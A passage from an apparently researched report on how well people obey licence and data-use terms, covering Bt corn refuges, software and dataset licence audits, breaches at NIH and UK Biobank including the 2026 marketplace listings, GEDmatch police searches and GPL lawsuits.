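A mixed refuge is biologically worse than a separate block against caterpillars that eat the ears. Pollen from the surrounding Bt plants fertilises the ordinary plants, so many of their kernels contain toxin. In field trials cited by EPA, 87 per cent of refuge kernels contained toxin when 5 per cent of the seed was ordinary, and 66 per cent did when 20 per cent was. On such kernels, 42 to 50 per cent of caterpillars with one copy of a resistance gene survived to adulthood, and 9 to 10 per cent of fully vulnerable ones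 did. In a separate block of ordinary corn, 62 to 74 per cent survived, whatever genes they carried. The mixture can therefore kill the insects that a refuge is meant to protect and spare those that are partly resistant. Caterpillars can also crawl between plants and eat a dose too small to kill them.

For this reason, Southern farmers who buy mixed seed still have to plant a separate refuge of 20 per cent. Few seem to do so, and EPA lists the spread of mixed seed among the likely reasons that compliance in the South fell. A farmer who buys seed with a refuge already mixed in could easily assume that nothing more is required, so the design of the product may have made farmers less likely to meet the contractual duty that remained.

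Whether the mixture is still the better choice depends on how many farmers would plant a proper refuge instead. A block of ordinary corn protects vulnerable earworms better, but in 2017 only 19 per cent of Southern growers surveyed had planted a large enough one. EPA cites a 2018 modelling study in which mixed seed delayed earworm resistance at least as long as separate blocks did, once the model allowed for farmers who break the rule. In other models, separate blocks work better if compliance can be raised. The case for mixing the seed is stronger for rootworms, because they eat roots and pollen is not a problem.

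### Attempts to tighten the rule since 2020

In 2020 EPA proposed stricter enforcement for seed that requires a separate refuge. Companies would have to visit the farm after every sale of such seed, according to DTN Progressive Farmer's *How to Save Bt* (2020). Hamby and Dively explain that a Southern farmer who failed one inspection would lose the right to buy any Bt corn, including the mixed kind, for two years. The proposal would have raised both the chance of detection and the penalty for a first violation, the two weakest parts of the existing system.

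The National Cotton Council questioned whether EPA had the legal authority to penalise growers in this way, according to Agri-Pulse's *Objections raised to EPA proposal to protect use of Bt traits*. EPA published a revised framework in December 2021. Its public guide to the rules still describes the milder penalty, under which a farmer loses access to one company's seed only after failing two years in a row.

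A more recent EPA proposal would require farmers to buy refuge seed at the same time as Bt seed. Dominic Reisig and Katherine Dentzman, who study corn pests and farmers' decisions, assessed it in NC State's *How social science helps keep bugs off corn* (April 2026). Reisig calls it a step in the right direction but thinks it still places too much responsibility on growers. Seed companies have little incentive to promote refuge seed, and high-yielding varieties without Bt are scarce. A new variety takes about five years to reach the market, so a rule that took effect quickly could force farmers to buy seed they consider inferior. Farmers could also buy the refuge seed and not plant it.

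## Audits of software code and training datasets

Software is easier to inspect than seed use. Millions of programs are public, so an auditor can examine them without the user's cooperation, whereas a seed company has to send someone to the farm to find out whether a customer planted a refuge. A software auditor looks for code that matches an earlier program, finds that program's licence and checks whether the copier did what the licence required.

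Most audits concern two duties, attribution and copyleft. Attribution means crediting the source. Copyleft requires anyone who distributes a program built on the licensed code to release the new program's source code under the same licence. In effect, it forbids using the code in a product whose source code stays secret. The best-known copyleft licence is the GNU General Public License (GPL).

Each step of an audit can produce a false alarm. Two programmers may write the same few lines independently or take them from the same third source. Someone who did copy the code may have bought a separate licence, or may have published the source code somewhere the auditor didn't look. Auditors therefore usually report potential breaches rather than confirmed ones.

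### Copyleft code in Android apps

Compiling source code into machine instructions removes much of what a reader would recognise, but some text and many function names survive. Duan, Bijlani and colleagues (2017), in *Identifying Open-Source License Violation and 1-day Security Risk at Large Scale*, used these traces to compare 1.6 million free Android apps with about 8,000 popular open-source programs. Their tool, OSSPolice, flagged an app if it contained code under the GPL or a stricter related licence and the tool couldn't find the app's own source code online. It flagged more than 40,000 apps, about 2.5 per cent.

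The matching seems fairly reliable. In a test on apps with known contents, at least 82 per cent of the matches were correct, and Duan and colleagues set a stricter threshold before counting violations. Whether the matched apps breached their licences is much less certain. One program for displaying PDF files, MuPDF, appeared in 34,055 apps. Its owner also sells licences that free the buyer from copyleft, and Adobe's licensees may use it too. The owner returned a shorter list, limited to apps whose developers were not its customers, but Duan and colleagues don't give its length. The true number of breaches could be far below 40,000.

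They also emailed ten developers of flagged apps to ask for the source code, and none provided it. A developer with a paid licence could rightly refuse, so this is weak evidence of a breach. But one developer had advertised its app as GPL-licensed and still refused, offering the code of a different app that it described as 99 per cent similar.

Developers had a financial motive, since the two leading alternatives to the copyleft PDF programs cost money. They also faced little risk of enforcement. The volunteers behind FFmpeg, a video tool that OSSPolice found in thousands of apps, told Duan and colleagues that they lacked the resources to enforce their licence.

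### Code copied from Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers answer each other's questions, often with short pieces of code called snippets. Its licence requires anyone who republishes a snippet to credit the source and to share adapted work under a compatible licence. Baltes and Diehl (2018), in *Usage and Attribution of Stack Overflow Code Snippets in GitHub Projects*, searched for copied snippets in public Java projects on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. They counted a copy as credited if the file linked to the question or answer it came from.

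| Method | Snippets | Where they searched | Copies found | Credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten search patterns | The 10 that programmers linked to most | 13.3 million files | 4,198 | 9.6% |
| Software that detects copied code | 222, mostly popular | 2,313 popular projects | 297 | 23.6% |
| Exact matching | More than 23,000 | 64,281 projects | 1,369 | 7.6% |

Baltes and Diehl conclude that programmers credit at most a quarter of copied snippets. They checked for false matches with unusual care. In the third search they discarded snippets that were also available elsewhere, were too simple to be distinctive, or had appeared on GitHub before Stack Overflow. They also asked project owners about individual matches from the first search. Of the 74 who answered, 43 confirmed the copying, 11 didn't know and 20 denied it. On inspection, eight of the 20 denials looked justified, which suggests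 a false-match rate of about 11 per cent, too low to change the conclusion.

Even fewer projects complied with the whole licence. At most 1.8 per cent of those containing a snippet both credited it and had a compatible licence. This is probably due more to a badly chosen licence than to careless programmers. Stack Overflow uses a Creative Commons licence, although Creative Commons advises against using its licences for software. Baltes and Diehl found only one common software licence, version 3 of the GPL, that might be compatible.

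Many programmers didn't know the rule. Of 87 project owners who answered a survey, 67 per cent were unaware that they had to credit the source. *Open Source, Hidden Costs* (2025), a review of research on licence management, also attributes continuing problems to poor understanding of licences. Programmers also seem to overstate how often they credit sources. In a separate survey by Baltes and Diehl of 122 programmers, 40 per cent said they had added a link the last time they copied a snippet, well above the share in any of the three searches.

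Baltes and Diehl contacted seven of the people who wrote the answers that programmers linked to most, and four replied. Three of the four hadn't known about the licence when they posted their code, and none was much concerned about getting credit.

### Unlicensed code and code written by AI

The largest recent audit covers nearly all public open-source code. Jahanshahi, Vasilescu and Mockus (2026), in *Ensuring Open Source Integrity*, identified 212 million pairs of projects in which one contained at least ten files that had appeared earlier in the other. They compared the licences in each pair and rated 39 per cent of the pairs as high risk for non-compliance.

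That figure is not a breach rate, because it includes copying of code that had no licence to breach. Copying unlicensed code may still infringe copyright, which reserves all rights by default, so Jahanshahi and colleagues rated any such copying as high risk. For a further test, they sampled high-risk pairs roughly in proportion to each type, and the make-up of that sample implies that the original project had no licence in about 90 per cent of high-risk pairs. High-risk copying of licensed code made up roughly 4 per cent of the 212 million pairs. This share is approximate, because the audit looked only for separate licence files, and some projects state their licence elsewhere.

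To check compliance, companies often use tools that read a program's list of declared components. Only 2.4 per cent of the sampled high-risk pairs had a declared link, so these tools would miss nearly all of the copying.

AI assistants can also separate code from its licence, since a programmer who accepts a suggestion may never see where it came from. In *On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses* (2025), researchers asked ChatGPT to write code for which a copyleft version already existed, and measured how similar the results were. In the worst case, 3.35 per cent of the answers were close enough to suggest a possible breach. The risk was higher when the request included some of the surrounding code, as requests made in the middle of a project often do. Similarity doesn't prove copying, and a rate measured on a chatbot from early 2025 or before may not hold for the AI agents that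 now write whole programs. A programmer who breaks a licence this way has usually had no chance to read it. *CodeGenLink* (2025) describes a tool that searches for the likely origin and licence of generated code.

### Datasets that lose their labels

Different groups collect, clean and combine training data, and each may upload its version under a new licence label. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traced 1,858 text datasets that developers use to fine-tune language models (train them further for particular tasks). Lawyers and AI researchers compared what each dataset's creators had said about its licence with the labels on download sites.

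More than 70 per cent of the datasets had no licence listed on the popular hosting sites. Mahari and colleagues went back to the datasets' authors and reduced the share with no known licence to 30 per cent, so many authors had set terms that the hosting sites didn't show. Where Hugging Face, the main site for sharing datasets and models, did list a licence, 66 per cent of the labels analysed put the dataset in the wrong category of permitted use, often a more permissive one than the authors had intended. Some of these mismatches may arise because the audit cautiously applied the strictest licence whenever a dataset had several.

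A flow-down clause can't work if the terms are lost when material is copied. If, hypothetically, each new upload kept the correct licence label 80 per cent of the time, only about half of the copies would still have it after three uploads. A company that downloads a copy without that label and sells a product based on it may be breaking a research-only term in good faith.

Mahari and colleagues audited the labels on datasets but didn't track how people used the data, so they can't say how many people used a research-only dataset commercially. As an example of an apparent conflict, they report that the developers of WizardCoder, a model for writing code, released it for commercial use although they had trained it on output from OpenAI's models, whose terms restricted such use.

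Withdrawing a dataset doesn't reliably end its use either. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) examined nearly 1,000 papers that cite three controversial collections of images of people. One of these, DukeMTMC, consists of videos recorded on Duke University's campus. Its suppliers withdrew it in June 2019 after public criticism. In *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, an interim report on the research, Peng and colleagues counted at least 135 papers that used the data and were published after the withdrawal, many of them at leading conferences.

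Some of those researchers had probably finished their experiments before June 2019, and nobody knows how many papers there would have been without the withdrawal. Still, reviewers at prominent conferences evidently accepted the papers, although everyone in the field could have known about the controversy. Peng and colleagues also point to unclear licences and to derivatives, which are new datasets and models that others have made from the original. A derivative can stay in circulation after the original is withdrawn, and its users may not know what it contains.

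### What copiers do when someone tells them

These audits show that people often ignore licence terms when a breach is convenient and hard to see, but not what the same people would have done without a licence. Some programmers would probably have linked to Stack Overflow anyway, since a link helps them find the explanation again.

Jahanshahi and colleagues come closest to a comparison. They modelled whether other people had copied anything from each of about 570,000 projects, allowing for size, age, popularity and programming language. Copyleft projects were generally copied less than similar projects with permissive licences, which require little beyond credit, as we would expect if copyleft terms deter copying. In JavaScript, however, the reverse was true. Projects in the public domain, which impose no conditions, were copied less than average in JavaScript and Ruby. Jahanshahi and colleagues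 suggest that programmers may be unsure what public-domain status means in some countries. People who choose different licences may also write different kinds of code. The licence and its interaction with programming language account for less than 2 per cent of the variation that the model explains, so most copiers were probably paying attention to other things.

There is better evidence that people respond when someone points out the breach. After hearing from Baltes and Diehl, one team replaced a snippet because of a licence duty it had ignored. The maintainers of OpenJDK, a widely used version of Java, did the same because of legal concerns. But these two examples were volunteered, and Baltes and Diehl contacted hundreds of people, so most may have done nothing.

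Clearer evidence comes from a security programme in which Google emailed developers whose apps contained components with known flaws, and threatened to block updates to any app that still had them after a deadline. Duan and colleagues examined 300,000 past versions of 10,000 leading apps. For two components in the programme, use of the flawed versions rose until Google sent the emails and then fell quickly, while use of the flawed versions of two components outside the programme kept rising.

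Developers received the notice and the threat together, so the comparison can't show which mattered more. Developers also have their own reasons to fix a security flaw, whereas replacing a copyleft component may bring them only expense. Enforcement was also incomplete, as nearly 5,000 apps still contained a flawed version of OpenSSL in updates released after the deadline. Even so, an app store could check licences in the same way, and Duan and colleagues propose that it should. Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues (2024) report in *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Learning Model and Dataset Documentation* that developers often give licence compliance low priority, partly because enforcement is limited.

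### "Good, not Evil"

Code audits work because copying leaves a trace in the code. They cannot find breaches of a clause against harmful use, because a program that helps someone track dissidents can be identical to one that helps a shop track parcels. Evidence about the influence of such clauses is anecdotal.

The oldest well-known example is the "Good, not Evil" line in the *JSON License*. Douglas Crockford, who popularised the JSON data format, added it in 2002, with the American government's language about "evildoers" in mind. He also used the licence for other programs, including JSLint, which checks JavaScript code for mistakes.

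Crockford said that a lawyer from IBM wrote to him about once a year to ask for an exception. IBM was fairly sure that it wouldn't use the software for evil but couldn't say the same about its customers. Crockford gave permission for "IBM, its customers, partners, and minions, to use JSLint for evil". A message on the legal mailing list of Debian, a free operating system, quoted the story in *The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil* (2010) as a sign that Crockford made exceptions.

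Other careful users had similar trouble. Meeker (2019), a lawyer, writes in *Good and not Evil* that clients had been asking for years what to do about the clause. The software company Black Duck complains that the licence defines "Software" but not "Good" or "Evil", and considers the clause enough to disqualify the licence as open source even if it did define them. The Apache Software Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects, re-examined the licence in 2016. In the debate that followed, elw (2016), a reader of the news site LWN, wrote in *Apache and the JSON license* that National Security Agency employees would say their surveillance of Americans was good.

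The maintainers of JSHint, a tool descended from JSLint, asked more than 200 contributors for permission to change the licence so that they could remove the clause. Pennisi, who took part, admits that it would have been far easier to delete the line without explanation. The maintainers didn't do that because they respected the original author and licences in general, although they saw the clause as a joke at the expense of software licensing.

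Later licences define harm more carefully. The Hippocratic License, which the programmer Coraline Ada Ehmke published in 2019, refers to human rights instead of evil. A clearer standard helps well-meaning users comply, but it doesn't make it any easier for outsiders to see what users do with the software. Counting the projects that adopt such a licence would measure how popular it is with suppliers, but not whether it affects users.

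In the documented cases, people who took licences seriously and had no evil plans responded to Crockford's clause by avoiding the software. Crockford also heard from people who decided not to use it because they worried that somebody else might consider their use evil, even though they didn't think it was, but people who intended harm had no reason to write to him.

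## Violation records of genetic and health databases

Outsiders can't audit the use of medical data the way they can audit public code, because a researcher who breaks the terms usually does so on a private computer. Most of the evidence therefore comes from suppliers' records of their own users. Two large suppliers have published details: the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and UK Biobank, a British charity that holds health data on 500,000 volunteers.

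### The 38 violations on NIH's list

NIH runs dbGaP, the Database of Genotypes and Phenotypes, which stores genetic data alongside information about people's traits and illnesses. A committee checks each request for restricted data against the limits that participants set when they consented. Some agreed only to research on one disease, and others ruled out commercial use. The data use agreement confines researchers to the project they described and bans attempts to identify participants.

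By July 2018 NIH had approved 42,292 data access requests and recorded 38 violations, or 0.1 per cent, according to its *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations*. NIH's *Summary of Database of Genotype and Phenotype (dbGaP) Policy Compliance Violations* briefly describes each case. The table sorts the cases by who seems to have made the mistake, although one or two could fit more than one category.

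| NIH's category | Cases | Mistakes by NIH or by the scientists who supplied the data | Breaches by users or their institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data submission | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Research use or data access | 24 | 11 | 13 |
| Data security | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Publication embargo | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 38 | 20 | 18 |

More than half of the violations were therefore not breaches by users. In some, NIH's software gave researchers the wrong files or a committee approved a request by accident. In others, scientists submitted data from people who had not agreed to share it.

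Seven of the 18 user breaches involved research that the approved request didn't cover. One researcher put restricted data on a file-sharing site, where three unapproved people downloaded it. Another gave data to a journal's staff, who had asked for it so that reviewers could check a paper. Four cases concerned the embargo, a period in which only the scientists who collected the data may publish on it. Nobody on the list had tried to identify or contact a participant.

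NIH suspended access in 14 of the 18 cases, for one to six months. Three of the four embargo breaches led to six-month suspensions, as did the upload to the file-sharing site, even though NIH says that embargo violations do not affect the protection of participants. NIH therefore enforced the embargo, which protects other scientists' credit, at least as strictly as the clauses that protect participants.

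### Why 0.1 per cent is not a breach rate

NIH learns of violations in only a few ways, according to *Human Genomic Data* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Committees read the reports that researchers file when they renew their access or finish a project, and some researchers and whistleblowers report violations. Unless it already suspects a problem, NIH does not check whether researchers encrypt the data or restrict access to the servers that hold it. GAO concluded that NIH may be missing violations that researchers don't report, and recommended proactive monitoring. NIH officials replied that comprehensive reviews would be difficult because the agency oversees so much research.

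If the 18 user breaches were all that occurred, users breached the terms in about 0.04 per cent of approved requests. The real rate depends on the share of breaches that NIH detects:

breach rate = recorded rate ÷ share detected

If NIH detects 5 per cent of breaches, there were about 360, or 0.9 per cent of requests. If it detects 1 per cent, there were 1,800, or 4.3 per cent. Nobody has measured what share NIH detects, so the records are compatible with either rate. Both rates may also understate breaches per project, because researchers have to reapply every year and a single long project may account for several requests.

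Some types of breach must also be more likely to be detected than others. A paper published during an embargo is public, and a researcher who has innocently strayed from the approved project will often describe the new work in the annual report. Someone who looked up a relative's genome would presumably not report it. NIH's list contains no identification attempts, but this is weak evidence that none took place.

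The later record has the same bias. NIH gave GAO information on 40 confirmed violations between July 2018 and May 2024. In ten of them, researchers had failed to cite the NIH database in a publication, which GAO doesn't regard as a security or data management violation. Seven involved research outside the approved request, and another seven were security breaches, such as a compromised server. Three involved research that broke limits on later use of the data, and three involved access by unapproved people. Committees imposed penalties in eight cases, and nine were still under investigation in September 2024. NIH often didn't penalize researchers who reported themselves and quickly fixed the problem, which is sensible because the agency depends on researchers to report violations themselves.

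Meanwhile, use of the data had grown enormously. In fiscal year 2023, NIH received about 47,200 requests for restricted data and approved around 78 per cent. If approvals ran near that pace throughout, forty violations in almost six years would be far below 0.1 per cent of them. The newer figures cover repositories besides dbGaP, so the two periods aren't strictly comparable. But one would expect the recorded rate to fall if requests multiplied while committees kept relying on the same reports and tips, even if researchers were no more careful than before.

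The NIH's All of Us programme, which collects health and genetic data from Americans, is stricter. Researchers must work on its own cloud platform, which raises an alert when somebody moves a large amount of data. The programme also audits researchers at random.

### UK Biobank's agreement and the copies it released

UK Biobank let researchers download data for 12 years before it made a similar change. UK Biobank (2026) published this history in a June 2026 report by an Oversight Committee that the charity's board had appointed.

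UK Biobank, a charity, opened its data to researchers in 2012. It checked each applicant's background and removed names, addresses and health service numbers from the data. The researcher's institution then signed a non-negotiable material transfer agreement (MTA). The MTA allowed only the approved health research, prohibited passing the data to anyone else, and required researchers to delete their copies when the project ended, normally after three years. Institutions certified every year that they were complying. UK Biobank also checked published papers against the approved projects, and the papers' authors against the list of registered researchers.

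In 2021 UK Biobank opened a cloud platform to all researchers, mainly because whole genome sequences were too large to download. Other data remained downloadable until mid-2024, when UK Biobank began to require nearly all new projects to work on the platform. By then it had supplied downloads to more than 4,000 projects. About 3,000 of these projects were still running and could keep their copies until their agreements ended.

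Roughly 1,500 institutions had permission to download data before the change. About 700 institutions with expired agreements have not given the required confirmation that they deleted the data, despite reminders. If all 700 are among the 1,500, nearly half of the institutions that could download data have failed to confirm deletion, and the share is higher among those whose agreements have expired. Many may have deleted the files without sending the confirmation, which would fit the surveys showing that university offices lose track of their MTAs.

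This rate is hundreds of times higher than NIH's 0.1 per cent, probably mainly because UK Biobank could see every failure. It knew which institutions had to send it a confirmation and when, so it didn't rely on anyone to discover or report a breach. The comparison suggests that a low count of violations is weak evidence of compliance when the supplier has no such list to check.

### Patient data on GitHub

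Many journals ask researchers to publish the code behind their results, and some researchers have uploaded participants' data along with it. UK Biobank warned researchers about this in *Use of 3rd party code-sharing repositories* (2022). The warning evidently didn't stop the leaks. One exposed file contained millions of hospital diagnoses and appointment dates for more than 400,000 people.

Luc Rocher, a privacy researcher at Oxford, counted 110 legal notices that UK Biobank had sent to GitHub by late April 2026 to have files removed. The notices targeted 197 code repositories belonging to 170 developers (*UK Biobank health data keeps ending up on GitHub*, published under the name Cynddl). An editorial Rocher co-wrote, *Protecting health data at UK Biobank*, gives an earlier count of at least 80 notices and puts the number of researchers who have used the data at more than 22,000. The 170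 developers are equivalent to less than 1 per cent of those researchers, and some may have copied the files from somebody else's repository. Both counts of notices omit files that researchers took down when asked.

The notices rely on copyright law because GitHub never signed the MTA. Third parties who copied a file before GitHub removed it are not bound by the MTA either.

UK Biobank now looks for leaks itself. According to its *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories*, software searches the full history of files every day for participants' ID numbers, then an AI system assesses whether the data is real, and a person confirms it. This should considerably raise the chance of detection, but only for data posted in public.

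Almost all of these breaches seem to have been careless. The users weren't trying to gain anything, so a reminder or a tool that checked files before upload would have done more to stop them than a heavier penalty. The committee proposes that researchers have no local copy of the data, so that they can't upload it by mistake.

### The marketplace listings of April 2026

On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank to say that somebody was selling its data on Xianyu, a second-hand marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff found more than 160 listings, from about 100 sellers, that mentioned UK Biobank or similar projects. Most offered either help with analysis or statistics that were already public, but three appeared to offer records of individual participants.

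One seller claimed to have records on all 500,000 participants. Staff posed as a buyer, obtained screenshots and traced the data to a project at the Second Xiangya Hospital. The project's leader said a postgraduate had logged in with a colleague's credentials, exported the data and listed it for sale. Tongji Hospital gave a similar account of another listing, saying a temporary employee had used a registered researcher's login.

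The remaining listing is still unexplained. Its screenshot matched the data supplied to a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, but the file the hospital obtained from the seller matched a different project, led by the Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital.

UK Biobank had vetted the registered researchers whose logins were used, but the postgraduate and the temporary employee were not registered. Screening applicants offers little protection if they then share their passwords. The hospitals supplied these accounts of what happened, and UK Biobank acknowledges that it can't independently verify them.

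All three sellers appear to have taken their data from the platform. Its software blocked downloads of the original files but let researchers export their results, and nobody checked the exports. A user could slightly alter a table of patients and export it as a result. The rule against this relied only on users' promises and training.

None of the three listings offered whole genome sequences, the only kind of data that researchers have never been able to download. The same institutions had signed the same material transfer agreement for the sequences and for the data that was listed, so this is modest evidence that blocking downloads prevented leaks that the contract didn't. But genome files are also very large and harder to sell, which could explain the difference just as well.

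The firm UK Biobank employed to watch the internet for its data had missed the listings. An independent expert who advised the committee thought UK Biobank might never have learned of them without the email. A second anonymous informant wrote on 25 April about a Chinese training company, MUMDATA. Staff traced a screenshot in the company's teaching materials to a project at Soochow University, and were still investigating how it got into the materials when the committee reported.

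Alibaba removed the listings after the British and Chinese governments intervened. UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data, although a UK Biobank contractor obtained an extract from one seller.

### The bans and the closed platform

UK Biobank banned the Second Xiangya and Tongji hospitals from its data, and the Second Xiangya project team had to delete the copies it had downloaded in earlier years. UK Biobank also banned Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital and its collaborator, the China-Japan Union Hospital, but may reconsider those two bans after it finishes investigating the unexplained listing. It also wrote to the Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital, but the committee's report does not mention a ban on that hospital. The Information Commissioner's Office, the British privacy regulator, is investigating whether anyone committed a crime.

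On 23 April the charity also shut the platform to everyone and notified 28,582 researchers. The shutdown interrupted analyses, and users wrote in about thesis deadlines and funded projects. A gatekeeper that can't tell which users will commit the next breach may have to cut off all of them, including those who follow the rules.

The committee made nine recommendations, and the board accepted them. The most important is to check everything that leaves the platform, to keep individual participants' data from getting out. As with seed that has its refuge already mixed in, the supplier makes a breach difficult instead of relying on the user's promise. Checking by hand at full scale would take more than 80 full-time staff, and UK Biobank hopes to automate the work in 2027.

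Progress since June has been slower than planned. The Department of Health and Social Care published *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) in July. According to Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* (2026), this guidance focuses on the "Five Safes", a framework for assessing whether the data, projects, people, settings and outputs are safe. UK Biobank had adopted that framework years earlier, but for most of that time its "safe setting" was a material transfer agreement that required researchers to keep the data secure. The protection the framework provides therefore depends on what the supplier counts as safe.

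UK Biobank's chief executive, Rory Collins, announced in *UKB-RAP* (2026) that the platform would reopen in phases from September. Researchers would not be able to export results at first, and manual checking of exports, with limited capacity, would begin later in the year. Access would also depend on assurance from outside experts and approval from the bodies that supply health records, according to UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?*

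In mid-September users were still asking when they could log in. On 22 October Collins wrote that an outside security firm had cleared the platform but official approval was pending, according to *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) from the Chinese news outlet Caixin. The University of Manchester has scheduled a meeting for its UK Biobank users on 16 December to discuss the "staged reopening", but its *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) gives no date for access.

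After the closure, UK Biobank will readmit only institutions that have completed their training and annual reports and confirmed deletion for every finished project. This gives institutions that want new data a strong reason to send the missing confirmations, but those that have lost interest can keep ignoring the reminders. The committee also wants to audit a sample of the responses, which the MTA permits. Without audits, an institution could confirm deletion in good faith while a former student still had a copy on a laptop.

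### Police searches on GEDmatch

Keeping data on the supplier's own servers doesn't prevent misuse if the software allows what the terms forbid. GEDmatch is a website where people upload DNA test results to find relatives. In 2018 police used it to identify a serial murderer, the Golden State Killer, through his distant relatives. The site then limited police searches to murders and sexual assaults, but soon made an exception for a violent assault in Utah. After users objected, it changed its terms in 2019 so that police could search only the profiles of people who had opted in.

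In 2023 the news site The Intercept reported that some genealogists working on police cases had used a loophole in GEDmatch to see matches with people who had opted out. Nobody has published a reliable count of these searches. The genealogists depended on GEDmatch for their work and had a lot to lose if it banned them, but they may have felt that catching a murderer or identifying a body mattered more than a stranger's privacy setting. Conscience probably makes most researchers more careful with patients' data, but it may have led these genealogists to break the rules.

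A contract also can't stop a court from authorizing a search. In 2019 a Florida judge gave a detective a warrant to search all of GEDmatch, including the profiles of people who had not opted in to police searches.

### Copies that nobody can recall

Vetted institutions have a better record than the marketplace story suggests. When scientists mistakenly submitted data from 77 people who hadn't agreed to share it, NIH asked the 64 users who had downloaded the dataset to destroy it, and says it confirmed that they did. It reports the same result for 49 users in another case. Researchers have good reason to cooperate when the supplier knows who they are and they want more data later.

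Known harm is also small. In 14 years, UK Biobank has not become aware of anyone identifying a participant without that person's help. By 22 May 2026, a month after the listings became public, it had confirmed 158 withdrawals among the roughly 425,000 participants it could contact.

Rocher disputes how reassuring this is. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Oversight Committee report into data security*, he says that UK Biobank's data leaked publicly hundreds of times in a year and that two facts about a person can be enough to find them in it. The Guardian showed this with a participant who had agreed to help. The committee admits that there is little hard evidence on the risk and wants outside research, partly because newer AI models may make identification easier. Someone who had identified a participant for blackmail would be unlikely to tell the charity, so the absence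 of known victims has the same weakness as NIH's 0.1 per cent.

Even a very high compliance rate may not be enough, because one leaked copy can supply everybody who wants it. Suppose that each of 1,500 institutions has a copy and, independently of the others, a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it. The chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.999^1500 ≈ 0.78

or 78 per cent, although 99.9 per cent of institutions can be expected to keep their promise. A compliance rate that would satisfy a seed company, for which each violation does a little damage, can fail completely when a single violation is enough.

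Recall also fails once data reaches people the supplier can't identify. In one of NIH's cases, a scientist was able to upload restricted human sequences to an open database because a filter had been switched off. Partner databases in Europe and Japan had already copied the files when NIH asked for them to be removed. All three databases took the files down, but anyone could have downloaded them in the meantime without applying for access, so NIH had no list of approved users to contact.

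Medical data also stays sensitive for a long time. Participants cannot change their genome or an old diagnosis as they could a password, and a file that is hard to link to a name today may become easier to link as other datasets appear. AI models trained on participants' records add another kind of copy, since the committee sees a reasonable prospect that they could be prompted to reproduce those records.

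Inoue (2026) concludes in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures* that oversight must continue after a supplier grants access. This is practical on a platform where the supplier can watch and block exports, but much harder once files have left it. The project's leader at Tongji Hospital reported that staff had inspected every storage device the temporary employee used and found no other UK Biobank data. UK Biobank can't verify this, and the inspection wouldn't show whether somebody else already had a copy.

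## Lawsuits over software licences, seed licences and web scraping

Court records leave out far more breaches than the records of NIH and UK Biobank, which could at least count the breaches they learned of. A breach ends in a lawsuit only if the supplier discovers it, the user won't settle and the supplier thinks the case is worth its cost. Lawsuits can therefore show what enforcement can make a defendant do, but not how often people obey a term.

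### Copyleft in routers and televisions

The GNU General Public License (GPL), the copyleft licence involved in many of the possible breaches that auditors found in Android apps, also covers Linux, the operating system in many routers and smart televisions. Manufacturers can use Linux free of charge but have to offer customers the source code. Harald Welte, a German programmer who helped write the part of Linux that filters network traffic, found that some router makers weren't doing so. In 2004 he won an injunction in a Munich court that stopped the German branch of one of them, Sitecom, from distributing a router until it complied. The court held that a company that breaks the GPL loses its rights under it, so Sitecom was infringing copyright and Welte could get the injunction without proving that he had lost money.

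Most companies gave in without a court judgment. By June 2006 Welte's project, gpl-violations.org, had counted 100 finished cases. These companies had little to gain from contesting the claims, because much of the code they had to release was already public, and an injunction could stop them from selling a product.

The first American suit over the GPL followed in September 2007, against Monsoon Multimedia. It concerned BusyBox, a set of small utilities that many devices use alongside Linux. According to FOSSA's *Analyzing 5 Major OSS License Compliance Lawsuits*, Monsoon settled by agreeing to publish its source code, appoint a compliance officer, tell earlier recipients about their rights and pay an undisclosed sum. The compliance officer may have been the most valuable concession, because it made someone inside the company responsible for following licences.

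In December 2009 the Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that supports BusyBox and other free software, sued 14 companies at once, including Samsung, JVC and Best Buy. Thirteen either settled or entered productive talks, according to Linux Today's *The GPL Wins Again*. The Conservancy says in *Previous Copyleft Litigation* that it never settles unless it believes the defendant has fully complied or is about to. If so, the suits changed what at least a dozen large companies shipped. But the Conservancy is judging its own results, and nobody has published a later inspection of the companies' products.

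The fourteenth defendant, Westinghouse Digital, lost by default. Webster (2010), in *GPL scores historic court compliance victory*, reports that the court awarded $90,000 in damages and nearly $50,000 in costs, and ordered the company to stop shipping products that contained BusyBox. Linux Today's *BusyBox and the GPL Prevail Again* recounts that Westinghouse had already applied for a state-law equivalent of bankruptcy and refused to hand over evidence. Because the company was closing down, it had little reason to fear the injunction or the debt.

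Defendants sometimes change their products even when they win. Christoph Hellwig, a Linux developer, sued VMware in Germany with the Conservancy's support, and lost because he couldn't prove to the court which parts of the code were his. After his appeal failed in 2019, VMware said it would remove the disputed Linux code, though it may have planned to do so for technical reasons. Hellwig's difficulty is common in free software, where hundreds of people may have written parts of one program and none clearly owns enough of it to sue.

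### Software Freedom Conservancy v. Vizio

In its current case, the Conservancy tries to avoid that problem by suing as a customer. It bought a Vizio television in 2018, found Linux in it but no offer of source code, and wrote to the company. Denver Gingerich, the Conservancy's director of compliance, said in a talk, *The story of the Vizio lawsuit*, that Vizio took five months to reply, sent six incomplete versions of the source code over about a year, and then stopped answering emails. A year later the Conservancy bought newer models and found that they didn't comply either.

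Vizio responded only partly to the letters. The Conservancy sued in October 2021, and Gingerich says the code Vizio has released since then still has gaps. Eight Linux modules in the television have no source code at all, although most are labelled as under the GPL. Vizio's build instructions produce about a million files and don't explain how to install any of them. Gingerich contrasts this with Samsung, which gives step-by-step instructions for installing modified software on one of its televisions. Samsung was a defendant in the 2009 suit, which may have had a lasting effect on it, though Samsung could also have other reasons for providing these instructions.

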